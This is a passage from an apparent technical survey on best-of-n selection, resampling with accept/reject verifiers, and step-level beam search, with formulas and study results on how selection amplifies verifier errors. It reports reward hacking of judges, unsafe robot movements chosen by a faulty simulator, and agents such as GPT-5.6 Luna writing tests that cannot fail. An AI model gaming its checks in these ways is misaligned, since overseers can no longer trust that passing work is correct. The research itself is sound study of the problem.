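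Best-of-n does better when answers are simply right or wrong. The first term then falls exponentially, as e^(−n/C), so a modest n is enough, and best-of-n with the right n comes close to the best that any method can guarantee. The right n is hard to find because it depends on how wrong the judge is about the particular question. Huang and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for individual prompts.

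They also tested this by having a model write 20,000 answers to each question and drawing pools of different sizes from them. On the GSM8K word problems, with a small reward model called OASST as the judge, accuracy rose and then fell as the pool size n grew, while the winning answer's score kept rising. This supports (b), and therefore (a), because the average winning score never falls as n grows.

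Most of their other judges performed better at large n. The next table gives the change in accuracy at n = 8,192, relative to a single answer, for one base model, Phi-3-Mini. The third column covers mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, and the last covers harder mathematics problems.

| Judge (parameters) | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6% | −5.6% | +3.3% |
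| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1% | +7.6% | +15.4% |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1% | +25.4% | +41.7% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +16.2% | +21.7% |

The margins of error are about 1 point for GSM8K and 4 to 6 points for the other two, so the only clear loss in the table is OASST on GSM8K. With a decent judge, choosing from thousands of samples was still more accurate than taking a single answer. The table doesn't show whether (b) holds for those judges, because accuracy may have been higher at some smaller n.

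### Counting wins instead of quality

The conclusion that best-of-n can be far from ideal depends on measuring quality as a number and averaging it. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, question whether this measure suits open-ended replies. Reward models learn from people's judgements of which of two replies is better, and it isn't clear that any true numerical quality exists behind those judgements. Sriraman and Block instead measure win-rate, which is how often the selected answer beats a fresh answer from the base model, with ties counting as half.

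They change the measure of the judge's error to match. The pairwise error, ε_pw, is how often the judge and the truth disagree about which of two ordinary answers is better, with a disagreement over whether the two tie counting as half. Multiplying all the scores by ten doesn't change which answer wins, so it shouldn't change the measured error. It leaves the pairwise error unchanged but would greatly change the squared error that Huang and colleagues use.

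Their bound on the shortfall in win-rate again has two terms. One is n·ε_pw·log(1/ε_pw), which grows with n. The other shrinks with n and measures how much of the comparator's output is too rare in the base model for n samples to reproduce. They prove that, for some judges and comparators, no method of choosing among samples can improve on the best balance of these two terms by more than a logarithmic factor. By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible selection method.

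The conclusions differ because of rare, excellent answers. Suppose a base model's replies mostly have a quality between 1 and 2, and one in a million has a quality of 100. A method that always returns the 100 has fifty times the expected quality of one that always returns a 2, but both beat ordinary replies almost every time. Huang and colleagues use examples with rare answers of this sort to show best-of-n falling short, and Sriraman and Block point out that such answers hardly affect win-rate.

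The better measure depends on the use. Win-rate is easier to defend for chat replies, where people's preferences are the only evidence. But in a search for a new proof or drug, the goal may be to find one exceptional answer.

The dispute mostly disappears when answers are either right or wrong. The win-rate then equals one half plus half the gain in accuracy, so raising accuracy from 40% to 90% gives a win-rate of 75%. Any method that is better on one measure is therefore better on the other. Huang and colleagues had already found that best-of-n is close to ideal in this case.

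The newer bound can even be less informative here. If 40% of answers are correct, 52% of random pairs are truly tied, with both answers right or both wrong. A judge with finely graded scores still ranks one above the other, which counts as half an error each time. Its pairwise error is then at least 0.26, even if it scores every correct answer above every wrong one and so always picks a correct answer when there is one. By n = 4, the growing term is above 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

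Sriraman and Block accept that very large n can do harm. One term in their bound grows with n and reflects this effect, and they say that best-of-n remains vulnerable to reward hacking. Their more favourable conclusion about best-of-n applies when n is chosen well.

### Where accuracy fell and where it kept rising

The steepest falls among recent measurements come from Yu and colleagues, whose GSM8K result appeared earlier as an example of claim (b). With the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the same judge, OASST, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from a peak of 11.5% to 8.5% by n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a mixed set of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7% by the same n, so selection rejected nearly every correct answer. Two newer judges from the Skywork series, with about 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, also produced a rise and fall on GSM8K, and did worse than OASST.

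These results support (b), and so (a) beyond the peak. But accuracy on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard was low even at its best. When few candidates are correct, wrong answers have many more chances to get the top score, and a small general-purpose judge is poorly suited to preventing this. The curve would probably be gentler with a strong mathematics judge and problems that the base model usually solves.

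Yano and colleagues tested stronger judges, all near the top of a 2025 benchmark for reward models. As the number of samples grew, accuracy kept rising, levelled off or fell, depending on the combination of judge, base model and problem set. It fell particularly often with one judge, RAMO, but even with RAMO it rose throughout on some problem sets. The cases where accuracy kept rising count against (b) as a general rule. They don't settle (a), because these judges' scores and accuracy aren't measured on a common scale.

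Even the rising curves often fell further behind a perfect judge as n grew. Yano and colleagues explain why. A perfect judge fails only when no candidate is correct, and the chance of that falls exponentially with n. If 40% of answers are correct, it is below 1% at n = 10. With an imperfect judge and normally distributed scores, the failure rate falls only roughly as a power of n, even when correct answers dominate the top scores. The equal-spread judge from the previous section, wrong about 10% of the time at n = 100, is still wrong about 2.5% of the time at n = 10,000. Over the range of n that most people can run, such slow improvement is easy to mistake for a plateau.

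All these accuracy curves come from small language models dating from 2024 or earlier. The curves show that accuracy sometimes falls as the number of samples grows, but they don't show where it peaks for the leading models of late 2026, which get more answers right to start with and are often paired with better judges.

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows the effect of the judge's errors more directly, because the experimenters introduced the errors deliberately. A model proposed up to 75 short sequences of movements for a robot arm. A physics simulator predicted the result of each, a scoring rule rated it for safety and progress, and the arm carried out the best one before the process repeated. The experimenters then made the simulator less accurate, either by adding errors of around 10 cm to the predicted positions of objects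 or by making the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. An accurate simulator rescored the chosen movements by the same rule, so predicted and true scores are on one scale and (a) can be tested directly.

In a task with a frying pan, increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the predicted score from 0.119 to 0.196, while the true score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. In another task, which involved handing over a soda, the success rate fell from 50% to 10%. These cases fit (a) and (b), but Khattar and colleagues chose them because they showed the effect strongly, and each percentage comes from only ten attempts.

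Across all 60 tasks and all three kinds of error, the share of attempts that succeeded safely rose from 43.8% with one candidate to 47.0% with 75 when the faulty judge chose among them, and to 49.8% with the accurate simulator. The faulty judge therefore gave about half the improvement that the accurate simulator did, and (b) did not hold on average between one and 75 candidates. The faulty judge was much less effective at preventing safety violations, which fell from 10.3% of attempts to 9.1%, compared with 4.5% with the accurate simulator.

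Khattar and colleagues also counted how often an unsafe movement was chosen when the judge was the simulator with wrong object positions. They reused saved pools of candidates and allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe. The chosen movement was actually unsafe in 95 decisions when they used the first 5 candidates from each pool, and in 161 when they used all 75. The extra candidates included more unsafe movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, and a stricter safety rule based on the same predictions would not have caught them.

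## What if the verifier only accepts or rejects?

Many verifiers accept or reject an answer instead of scoring it. A program passes its unit tests or fails them, and a language model asked whether an answer is correct may reply only yes or no. People usually use such a verifier for resampling, which means drawing and checking answers one at a time and returning the first that passes, up to some maximum number of attempts.

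### How often an accepted answer is correct

Let p be the chance that a sample is correct, t the share of correct answers that pass, and f the share of wrong answers that pass. A sample is correct and passes with probability p·t, and is wrong and passes with probability (1 − p)·f. Bayes' rule then gives

P(correct | accepted) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 5% of wrong ones (f = 0.05), and we draw 1,000 samples on a problem where 10% of samples are correct (p = 0.1). The verifier accepts 90 of the 100 correct answers and 45 of the 900 wrong ones, so 67% of accepted answers are correct. On a harder problem with p = 0.01, it accepts only 9 correct answers and about 50 wrong ones, and the figure drops to 15%. The verifier's error rates are the same, but the harder problem produces many more wrong answers for each correct one.

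Passing the verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 18 here. With this verifier, an accepted answer is more likely right than wrong only if p is above about 5%.

Audits often find more false negatives (correct answers that the verifier rejects) than false positives. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 28 defects in the verifiers for a set of coding tasks, of which 24 made the verifiers reject good work and 2 made them accept bad work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* gives one cause, which is that developers write tests to check one specific change, and these tests can reject other valid solutions. If f is zero, a low t only means that more attempts are needed. Otherwise, halving t lowers the accuracy of accepted answers exactly as much as doubling f.

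A strict verifier also does more harm when there are few attempts. Iyengar tested this on software-engineering agents, with a language model estimating whether each patch was correct. With a single attempt, rejecting every patch rated below 0.5 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because there was no second attempt to replace a good patch that the verifier rejected. The best policy was no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more.

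### What more attempts can and can't do

On a single problem, a rejection has no effect on the next sample. An answer accepted on the fortieth attempt is therefore exactly as likely to be right as one accepted on the first. If s = p·t + (1 − p)·f is the chance that a sample passes, Iyengar's formula for returning a correct answer within N attempts is

P(success) = (p·t / s) · (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

The first factor is the probability that an accepted answer is correct. The second is the probability that at least one answer passes, and only this one depends on N. With p = 0.1, the success rate rises from 9% at N = 1 to 51% at N = 10 and levels off at 67%. With p = 0.01, it levels off at 15%. In that case, at N = 50, the program returns an answer in 95% of runs and a wrong answer in about 80% of runs.

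At small N the ceiling hardly matters. Iyengar proves that false positives lower the chance of success by at most N·f. If f is 0.001, the loss over ten attempts is at most one percentage point.

Over a set of problems, the average accuracy of accepted answers usually falls as the limit on attempts rises. Easy problems produce a passing answer early and leave the loop, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where p is low. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B. In it, 58% of problems are easy (p = 0.87), 42% are hard (p = 0.13), every correct answer passes, and a quarter of wrong answers pass. After one rejection, 83% of the remaining problems are hard. Those values give the following results:

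| Maximum attempts | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | Nothing returned | Accuracy of returned answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 56% | 11% | 33% | 84% |
| 2 | 64% | 17% | 18% | 79% |
| 3 | 67% | 21% | 12% | 76% |
| 5 | 70% | 25% | 5% | 73% |
| 10 | 71% | 28% | 1% | 72% |

Going from one attempt to ten adds 15 points of correct answers and 17 of wrong ones.

The answers that the program returns are correct less often at a larger n, which is claim (b). But the extra attempts never replace a right answer with a wrong one, as they can when the verifier ranks answers. They only lead the program to return an answer where it would otherwise have returned none. Whether that is harmful depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

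Real problem sets do vary this much in difficulty. Iyengar notes that Llama-3-8B solves problems from one mathematics set 27% of the time on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would include a correct answer 96% of the time. At the measured solve rates, they would include one 61% of the time, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

### Resampling with real unit tests

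Stroebl and colleagues measured the false positives of the original tests in HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks. They counted a program as correct if it passed the larger hidden suite, HumanEval+ or MBPP+. They dropped tasks where a program passed the larger suite but failed the original tests, so t was 1 and the only errors were false positives. Most models generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval and at least 50 on MBPP.

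The weaker the model, the larger the share of wrong programs among those that passed the tests. For several models, the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked program from GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could make those models match it. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests.

They then gave each correct answer a value of 1, each wrong answer a penalty of between 0 and 8, and a blank a value of 0. They did not count the compute used. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero, because the model's accepted answers had a negative average value. For the Code Llama and Command families, errors among accepted answers grew much more slowly with the number of attempts, and the best limit was much higher when the penalty was low.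 Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. They also offer no evidence about which penalty applies in practice, so "often fewer than 10" reflects their chosen range of penalties as much as the models.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, include GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1, Phi-3, Cohere's Command models, Code Llama, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and CodeGen. GPT-4o, the most accurate of them, already gained almost nothing from resampling on HumanEval, so these tasks can't show the best number of samples for current models. The ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any model, but its height depends on p, t and f, which need measuring again when the model or the tasks change.

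### Stronger models make errors that pass more often

Iyengar reanalysed the same HumanEval programs and got a seemingly opposite result. Only 1.5% of Vicuna-7B's wrong programs passed the original tests, compared with 31% of GPT-4o's. Across 17 models, this rate had an almost perfect positive correlation with accuracy.

Iyengar presents the result as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues, but the two use "false positive rate" for different quantities. Iyengar's is f, the share of wrong programs that pass, while Stroebl and colleagues use the share of passing programs that are wrong, which also depends on p. Suppose, with made-up accuracies, that the weak model writes a correct program 10% of the time and the strong one 85%. With t = 1 and the two measured values of f, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared with 5% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong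 programs are far more likely to pass, but it writes so few that its passing programs are still more likely to be correct.

This suggests that the mistakes better models still make are harder to catch. Part of the pattern may come from where the threshold is set. Iyengar also looked at 19 reward models that accepted any answer above a fixed score. For 16 of the 19, wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama passed more often than those from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's correct answers passed, this was true for only 9 of the 19. This adjustment isn't possible for unit tests, which have no threshold.

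Asking several language-model judges and taking the majority can raise the ceiling, but only if it raises t/f. A majority vote does not correct a mistake that most of the judges make. Iyengar compared one judgement with the majority of nine. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the majority accepted fewer wrong answers and more correct ones, and success at N = 64 rose by 4.8 points. On competition mathematics, acceptance of wrong answers rose from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct ones from 93.1% to 95.5%. Acceptance of wrong answers rose proportionally more, so t/f fell slightly, and success barely changed.

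### Is passing a thin test suite persuasion?

By the definition used here, every false positive is a persuasive falsehood, but "persuasive" is a poor fit for unit tests, because a wrong program can pass just because the tests miss its error. One HumanEval task is to return the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B wrote a function that also cuts off their decimals, so 2.5 comes back as 2. It passed because the original tests used only whole numbers. Stroebl and colleagues also found that false positives followed instructions about naming, comments and line length less often than correct programs did. A person reading the code might therefore trust it less, although the study measured style, not whether readers spotted the errors.

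In research on automatic program repair, a patch that passes its tests is called "plausible", whether or not it is correct. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined plausible patches from three coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the issue. When the researchers ran the rest of the developers' tests, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed. They then looked for patches that behaved differently from the human fix, inspected a sample by hand, and estimated that about 11% of plausible patches were incorrect. In one case, a geometry library wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a setting was off. The agent's patch skipped the check whenever the setting was off, which stopped the false reports but also let coordinates that were actually imaginary through.

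Human reviewers reject far more than 11%. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed patches from models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. Many of those rejections were for poor code quality, so the rejection rate is not an estimate of how many passing patches were wrong, but it does show that patches that pass the tests often fail to convince an expert.

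"Persuasion" fits better when a language model writes the tests, because the same misunderstanding can produce both a wrong program and tests that accept it. Stroebl and colleagues used only human-written tests and left this case open. *Verification Trap* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied it by inserting a misleading sentence into programming tasks. One model wrote 64 programs per task, and tests written from the same description were used to choose which to keep. With a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on HumanEval+, the misleading sentence raised the share of tasks where a wrong program was selected although a correct one was available from 4.7% to 12.0%. The tests contained fewer inputs that contradicted the false sentence. Removing the sentence from only the test-writing prompt, with the programs unchanged, reduced the errors, but adding more tests written with the sentence still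 in the prompt helped little. Because the misunderstanding was planted, these figures don't show how often one arises naturally.

Newer agents also write tests that can't fail. In an example from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna checked a simulated movement with a margin of error larger than the movement, so a program predicting no movement would have passed. Luna's program passed its own tests but failed all six independent checks.

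### Proof checkers

With a proof checker, f is zero, and the formula gives 100% for any p and t above zero. This makes resampling useful even when correct answers are very rare. If one attempt in a million at an open problem succeeds, a verifier that passes one wrong attempt in ten thousand would still be wrong about 99% of the answers it accepts.

*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests AI systems on 68 unsolved problems and accepts only proofs written in Lean, a formal language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. Of the five systems tested, GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero. Adamczewski and Bloom write that with Lean, "an accepted proof is a proof", whereas a hand-written program that checks solutions to one particular problem can accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. The kernel is still software, however, and in July 2026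 Lean's developers fixed a bug that let a maliciously written program get a false proof accepted (Lean, 2026).

Mistakes in the formal statement are a more common problem. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a library of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, whose contributors have corrected 291 that did not express the intended claim. Automated provers regularly attempt the whole library, and people who inspect the results mainly find errors in the statements. Few attempts at a real open problem succeed, but a statement with a missing condition may be easy to prove or refute, so by Bayes' rule flawed statements account for a disproportionate share of the accepted proofs.

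## Does choosing reasoning step by step make the problem worse?

A solution to a hard mathematics problem can run to thirty steps, and best-of-n makes no choice until all n solutions are finished. If a solution goes wrong at step 2, the computing spent on the other 28 steps is wasted. Verifier-guided search tries to avoid this by scoring partial solutions and dropping the bad ones early. Its simplest common form is step-level beam search, which Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, set out roughly like this:

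1. The base model writes K possible first steps.
2. A process reward model scores them, and the program keeps the b with the highest scores.
3. The base model writes K/b possible next steps for each partial solution the program kept, which makes K candidates again.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the b surviving solutions are finished.

The program then usually returns the finished solution with the highest score. The number b is called the beam width.

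Joo and Klabjan point out that best-of-n and greedy selection are the two extremes of this procedure. If K and b are both 16, each partial solution gets one continuation and the program drops none, so it chooses among 16 independent solutions at the end, which is best-of-16. If K is 16 and b is 1, the program keeps only the top-scored continuation at every step, which is greedy selection.

In the jacket example, right and wrong solutions can both begin by calculating that 25% of £80 is £20, so the price rises to £100. At the second step, one continuation takes 25% off £100 and another takes off "the same 25%, £20". If the verifier scores the wrong one slightly higher and b is 1, the search discards the correct solution before the base model has finished writing it.

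Choosing at every step also applies much stronger selection than best-of-n for the same amount of generated text. Suppose solutions have 30 steps and a greedy search picks among four continuations each time, so that it generates as many steps as best-of-4. Each choice adds about 0.64 nats of KL divergence, as much as best-of-4 adds in total, so 30 steps add about 19 nats (a little less if the base model often repeats itself). Best-of-n would need about 500 million samples to reach the same divergence. Best-of-4 can make a particular wrong solution at most four times as frequent, while the greedy search can make it up to 4³⁰ times as frequent. A wrong solution far too rare to appear in an ordinary pool of samples can therefore become the usual output if each of its steps scores well. Search can make a rare correct solution common in the same way, which is why people use it.

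### How a doomed step wins

Joo and Klabjan call a partial solution viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer. The others are doomed. A greedy search goes wrong when a doomed candidate outscores every viable one. For this to happen, the verifier's error on the doomed candidate must be large enough to lift its score from its lower value to above the best viable candidate's score.

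They put a floor under the chance of this by picking a cutoff score. If every viable candidate scores below the cutoff and at least one doomed candidate scores above it, the search must choose a doomed one. Let there be v viable and d doomed candidates. If each viable one stays below the cutoff with probability at least a, and each doomed one exceeds it with probability at least r, then

P(search picks a doomed step) ≥ aᵛ · (1 − (1 − r)ᵈ)

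This is true for any cutoff, so one can use the cutoff that gives the highest lower bound. A weak base model raises both factors because it writes fewer steps that can still lead to a correct answer and more that can't.

Generating more candidates makes the pool more likely to contain a viable step, but it also gives the verifier more doomed steps to overrate. Suppose 10% of continuations are viable, a viable step should score 2 points higher than a doomed one, and the verifier's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.

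| Continuations | None is viable | Some are viable, but a doomed one wins | A viable one wins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| 16 | 19% | 20% | 61% |
| 64 | 0.1% | 13% | 87% |

Going from 4 to 16 continuations quadruples the share of steps lost to a misleading outlier, but the search still stays on a viable path twice as often. More candidates always help in this example because a higher score is always better evidence that a step is viable, so the result of Gui and colleagues for finished answers applies to the single step too. As with finished answers, extra candidates do harm only if the verifier's errors are systematic or larger on bad candidates. The analysis allows for a systematic bias, but the independent noise in its formulas isn't enough to make extra candidates harmful.

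A wider beam protects the search because a beam of width b loses its last viable path only if at least b doomed candidates outscore every viable one. Suppose there are 15 doomed candidates and each has a 10% chance of beating the best viable one. A greedy search would fail 79% of the time, since it takes only one doomed candidate to displace the viable path. With a beam of width four, at least four would have to beat the best viable candidate, and the chance of that is 6%.

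That calculation treats the 15 errors as independent. If they are all versions of the same mistake and the verifier overrates them together, either all of them outscore the correct candidate or none do, so the search fails 10% of the time whether it keeps one path or four. Joo and Klabjan propose a different selection rule for that case.

The risk also compounds with each step, because once none of the paths the program has kept is viable, no later choice can bring one back. If a search has a 2% chance of losing its last viable path at each step, the chance that it still has one is 55% after 30 steps (0.98³⁰) and 30% after 60.

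This doesn't by itself make search worse than best-of-n, because the base model's errors also accumulate from step to step. Suppose that, without any selection, each step has a 10% chance of ruining the solution. Then 4% of complete solutions are right. A pool of 16 contains a correct one half the time, and a pool of 64 does so 94% of the time. The search that succeeds in 55% of cases does slightly better than 16 independent samples and much worse than 64, though a judge still has to find the correct solution among the independent samples.

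The analysis assumes that the noise is normally distributed, independent across candidates, has the same spread for all candidates at a given step, and is no larger at later steps than at earlier ones. It gives a minimum failure rate, so the true rate may be much higher. The strict definition of "viable" also fits poorly with models that check their own work. A model that notices a mistake and starts again can recover from almost any partial solution, so its losses compound less.

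### When search falls behind

Yu, Li and Wang trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, to write solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems. They guided the search with two kinds of verifier, one that estimated the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer and one that scored whether each step was correct. They compared b solutions from beam search with b independent samples, for b from 1 to 32, and counted the problems where at least one solution was right.

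With a single solution, search was well ahead, by more than 20 percentage points on GSM8K with the step-correctness verifier. But independent sampling was ahead at 16 solutions, and search trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search guided by the other verifier fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. For DeepSeekMath, search at 32 solutions trailed by 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. The gap on the hardest problems grew to 33 points when the training data contained no problems of that difficulty.

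Beam search also generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so a comparison with equal compute would favour independent samples even more. However, these figures measure only coverage, and no judge had to choose a final answer.

They then looked for the point where failed searches went wrong, using beams of 8 with 64 candidates at each step. They counted a partial solution as valid if at least one of several trial completions reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of failures, depending on the model and problem set, the search had at least one valid partial solution among its candidates at some step but kept none of them. In the remaining failures, the base model wrote no valid partial solution at the step where the search went wrong.

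Two further results suggest that the verifiers' errors were systematic rather than independent. With the beam fixed at 8, generating more candidates per step did not improve coverage and sometimes lowered it, which can't happen in the table above. Choosing the 8 survivors almost at random also kept a valid path more often than choosing the 8 with the highest scores, by about 6 points on MATH and 11 points on the unfamiliar hardest problems.

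Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, had earlier measured final-answer accuracy on 500 MATH problems, using a PaLM 2 model from Google. They first trained a process reward model on the human step labels collected by Lightman and colleagues, but even plain best-of-n easily exploited it. They suspected that labels for GPT-4's solutions were a poor fit for PaLM 2's. So they trained another reward model on PaLM 2's own solutions, labelling each step by how often completions from that point reached the correct answer.

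Beam search with this verifier clearly beat best-of-n at small budgets, but its lead shrank as the budget grew towards 256 solutions, and it often fell behind best-of-n. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five groups by how often the base model solved them unaided. In the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. In the next two groups, beam search was consistently better, and in the hardest group no method made much progress. The researchers reason that the verifier is mostly right about easy problems, so selecting more strongly on its scores mainly amplifies any irrelevant features that raise those scores.

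The two studies seem to disagree about where search does worst because they measure different things. On a hard problem, one correct solution among 32 independent samples counts fully towards coverage, but it improves final accuracy only if the judge picks it. On an easy problem, most samples are already right, so a search that steers towards the verifier's mistakes can lower accuracy a lot. The decline on easy problems is the clearest example of claim (b) in step-by-step search.

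Snell and colleagues also tried lookahead search, where the base model writes up to three steps further before the verifier scores a candidate. This should make the scores more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods given the same amount of compute. They attribute this partly to exploitation of the verifier. But by their accounting, looking three steps ahead also quadrupled the compute used for each candidate, which could explain the poor result without any exploitation.

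Most later comparisons found step-by-step selection about as accurate as best-of-n. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its matching process reward model on 23 sets of mathematics problems. Best-of-8 averaged 72.7% and beam search about 72%. The difference was not statistically significant, although beam search generated considerably more text. Greedy selection scored 71.6% with 6 candidates per step and 71.2% with 20. At least one of eight independent samples was correct 79.8% of the time, so a better verifier could have selected more correct solutions.

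They also found that the correlation between the verifier's scores and whether the final answer was right was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. Best-of-n can use the more reliable late scores, but beam search has to use the early ones to choose which partial solutions to continue.

Joo and Klabjan found a similar weakness at small budgets, but it faded as the budget grew. They compared beam search with best-of-n on four benchmarks with two base models. At a budget of 16, beam search was ahead in one of the eight comparisons, level in one and behind in six. At 64, it was ahead in four, level in one and behind in three. Two of the benchmarks have only 30 problems each, so some of these differences are noise, but beam search's own accuracy was higher at 64 than at 16 in all eight comparisons.

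A program can also check its steps less often. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) varied the number of steps between checks, from one (beam search) up to a single check at the end (best-of-n). For a strong 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, checking every third step gave a peak accuracy on MATH-500 about 4 points higher than checking every step. A weaker general-purpose model did best on the same problems when every step was checked. This fits the idea that each check risks discarding a good path, and that a model that seldom goes wrong gains little in return. Checking less often also means the method writes fewer steps that it then discards, so part of the advantage comes from using that computation elsewhere.

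The verifier's quality also matters. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), beam search kept four partial solutions and tried 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each. The base model stayed the same, and only the verifier's training method changed. With 12 continuations and the larger of two underlying models for the verifiers, the best verifier led one trained only on final answers by 4.9 points on both problem sets. Another verifier, trained on automatically generated step labels, did much worse, and its results varied more with the number of continuations.

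### Exact scores and backtracking

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) proves that beam search can fail even when the verifier makes no errors. The verifier in the proof scores each partial answer by the average reward of the base model's completions of it. Many process reward models are trained on trial completions to estimate this average.

In a 20-digit version of their example, the base model writes strings of zeros and ones at random. Every string that starts with 1 earns 1/512 of a point. A string that starts with 0 earns a full point if its last ten digits are all 0, and nothing otherwise. Starting with 0 is therefore worth 1/1,024 of a point on average, half as much as starting with 1. A beam search that ranks partial strings by their average worth and keeps up to 512 of them has discarded every string starting with 0 by the tenth digit, so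 it earns 1/512 of a point. A search that instead picks each digit at random, weighted by the same averages, starts with 0 a third of the time and then always earns the full point.

The example depends on graded rewards. If answers are either right or wrong, the exact score of a partial solution is its chance of ending in a right answer, and at least one possible next step must score at least as high. A greedy program that could consider every possible next step would therefore always reach a correct answer, if the base model could write one. For ordinary mathematics questions, failures must come from errors in the scores or from good steps that the base model doesn't write.

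Small errors in the scores can build up over a long answer. In another example from Rohatgi and colleagues, valid strings contain only the letters a and b, and a program picks letters at random in proportion to their scores. Suppose the verifier overrates by 10% any partial string ending in a. The letter a then appears 52.4% of the time instead of 50%, which nobody would notice in a short string. In a string of 10,000 letters, it appears 5,238 times on average instead of 5,000, a shift of almost five standard deviations. These strings are all valid, so the error changes only their style. But if a verifier scores some turn of phrase slightly too high at each step of a proof, a long search could produce a proof that overuses it.

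Their remedy is an algorithm, VGB, that can erase steps as well as add them. It takes a random walk through partial answers. At each point, the weight for adding a step is the step's probability under the base model times its score, and the weight for erasing the last step is the current score. Suppose the current partial answer scores 0.6, and its only two continuations are equally likely and score 0.2 and 0.1. The weights for going forward are 0.1 and 0.05, and the weight for going back is 0.6, so the program goes back four times out of five. If the score of 0.6 had been accurate, the continuations would have averaged 0.6 too, and the program would have gone back half the time. Backtracking therefore helps when a mistake becomes visible a step or two after it happens.

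Rohatgi and colleagues prove that if the scores of partial answers are off by at most a fixed factor, and the scores of finished answers are exact, VGB can get arbitrarily close to the distribution that exact scores would give. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the answer's length, or with the square after a small change to the algorithm. Without exact scores for finished answers, VGB cannot fully correct the distribution, though it still limits how errors build up. So backtracking can correct for a verifier's error in scoring an early step, but not for a wrong answer that the verifier still scores highly when it is complete.

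Their tests used small tasks, such as completing strings of brackets and writing test cases for a Python function, not mathematical reasoning. On the Python task, VGB matched the desired distribution of answer lengths better than step-by-step sampling did, but was no better at matching the types of test case. It also generally needed more computation.

### What the surviving wrong solutions look like

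When beam search returns a wrong solution, each step has already scored high enough against the alternatives to be kept, so checking the verifier's scores for a weak step is less likely to reveal the mistake. The stronger form of claim (c) also requires the solution to convince someone other than the verifier, but the few examples that researchers have inspected are not very convincing to a person.

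Snell and colleagues found that some solutions ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others were only one or two steps long. Cinquin and colleagues also found that search returned solutions with fewer steps than best-of-n did. A verifier has fewer chances to find fault with a short solution, though readers also have less reason to believe it.

Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reward Adjustment*, collected steps from beam searches and labelled those that were mathematically wrong but scored highly. One step required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. Any careful reader would reject it, but the process reward model scored it 0.973, and the final answer was wrong.

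Song and colleagues attribute the high scores of wrong steps to features unrelated to correctness, such as stock phrases and the length of a step. They looked for patterns inside the verifier that were more active on the wrong, high-scoring steps than on all other steps, and averaged out their influence on the score. This raised the accuracy of beam search by an average of 2.9 points on MATH and 1.6 on GSM8K. But the scores of the wrong steps fell by only about 0.04, so the patterns account for a small part of the overrating. The comparison also doesn't establish that the patterns represent style.

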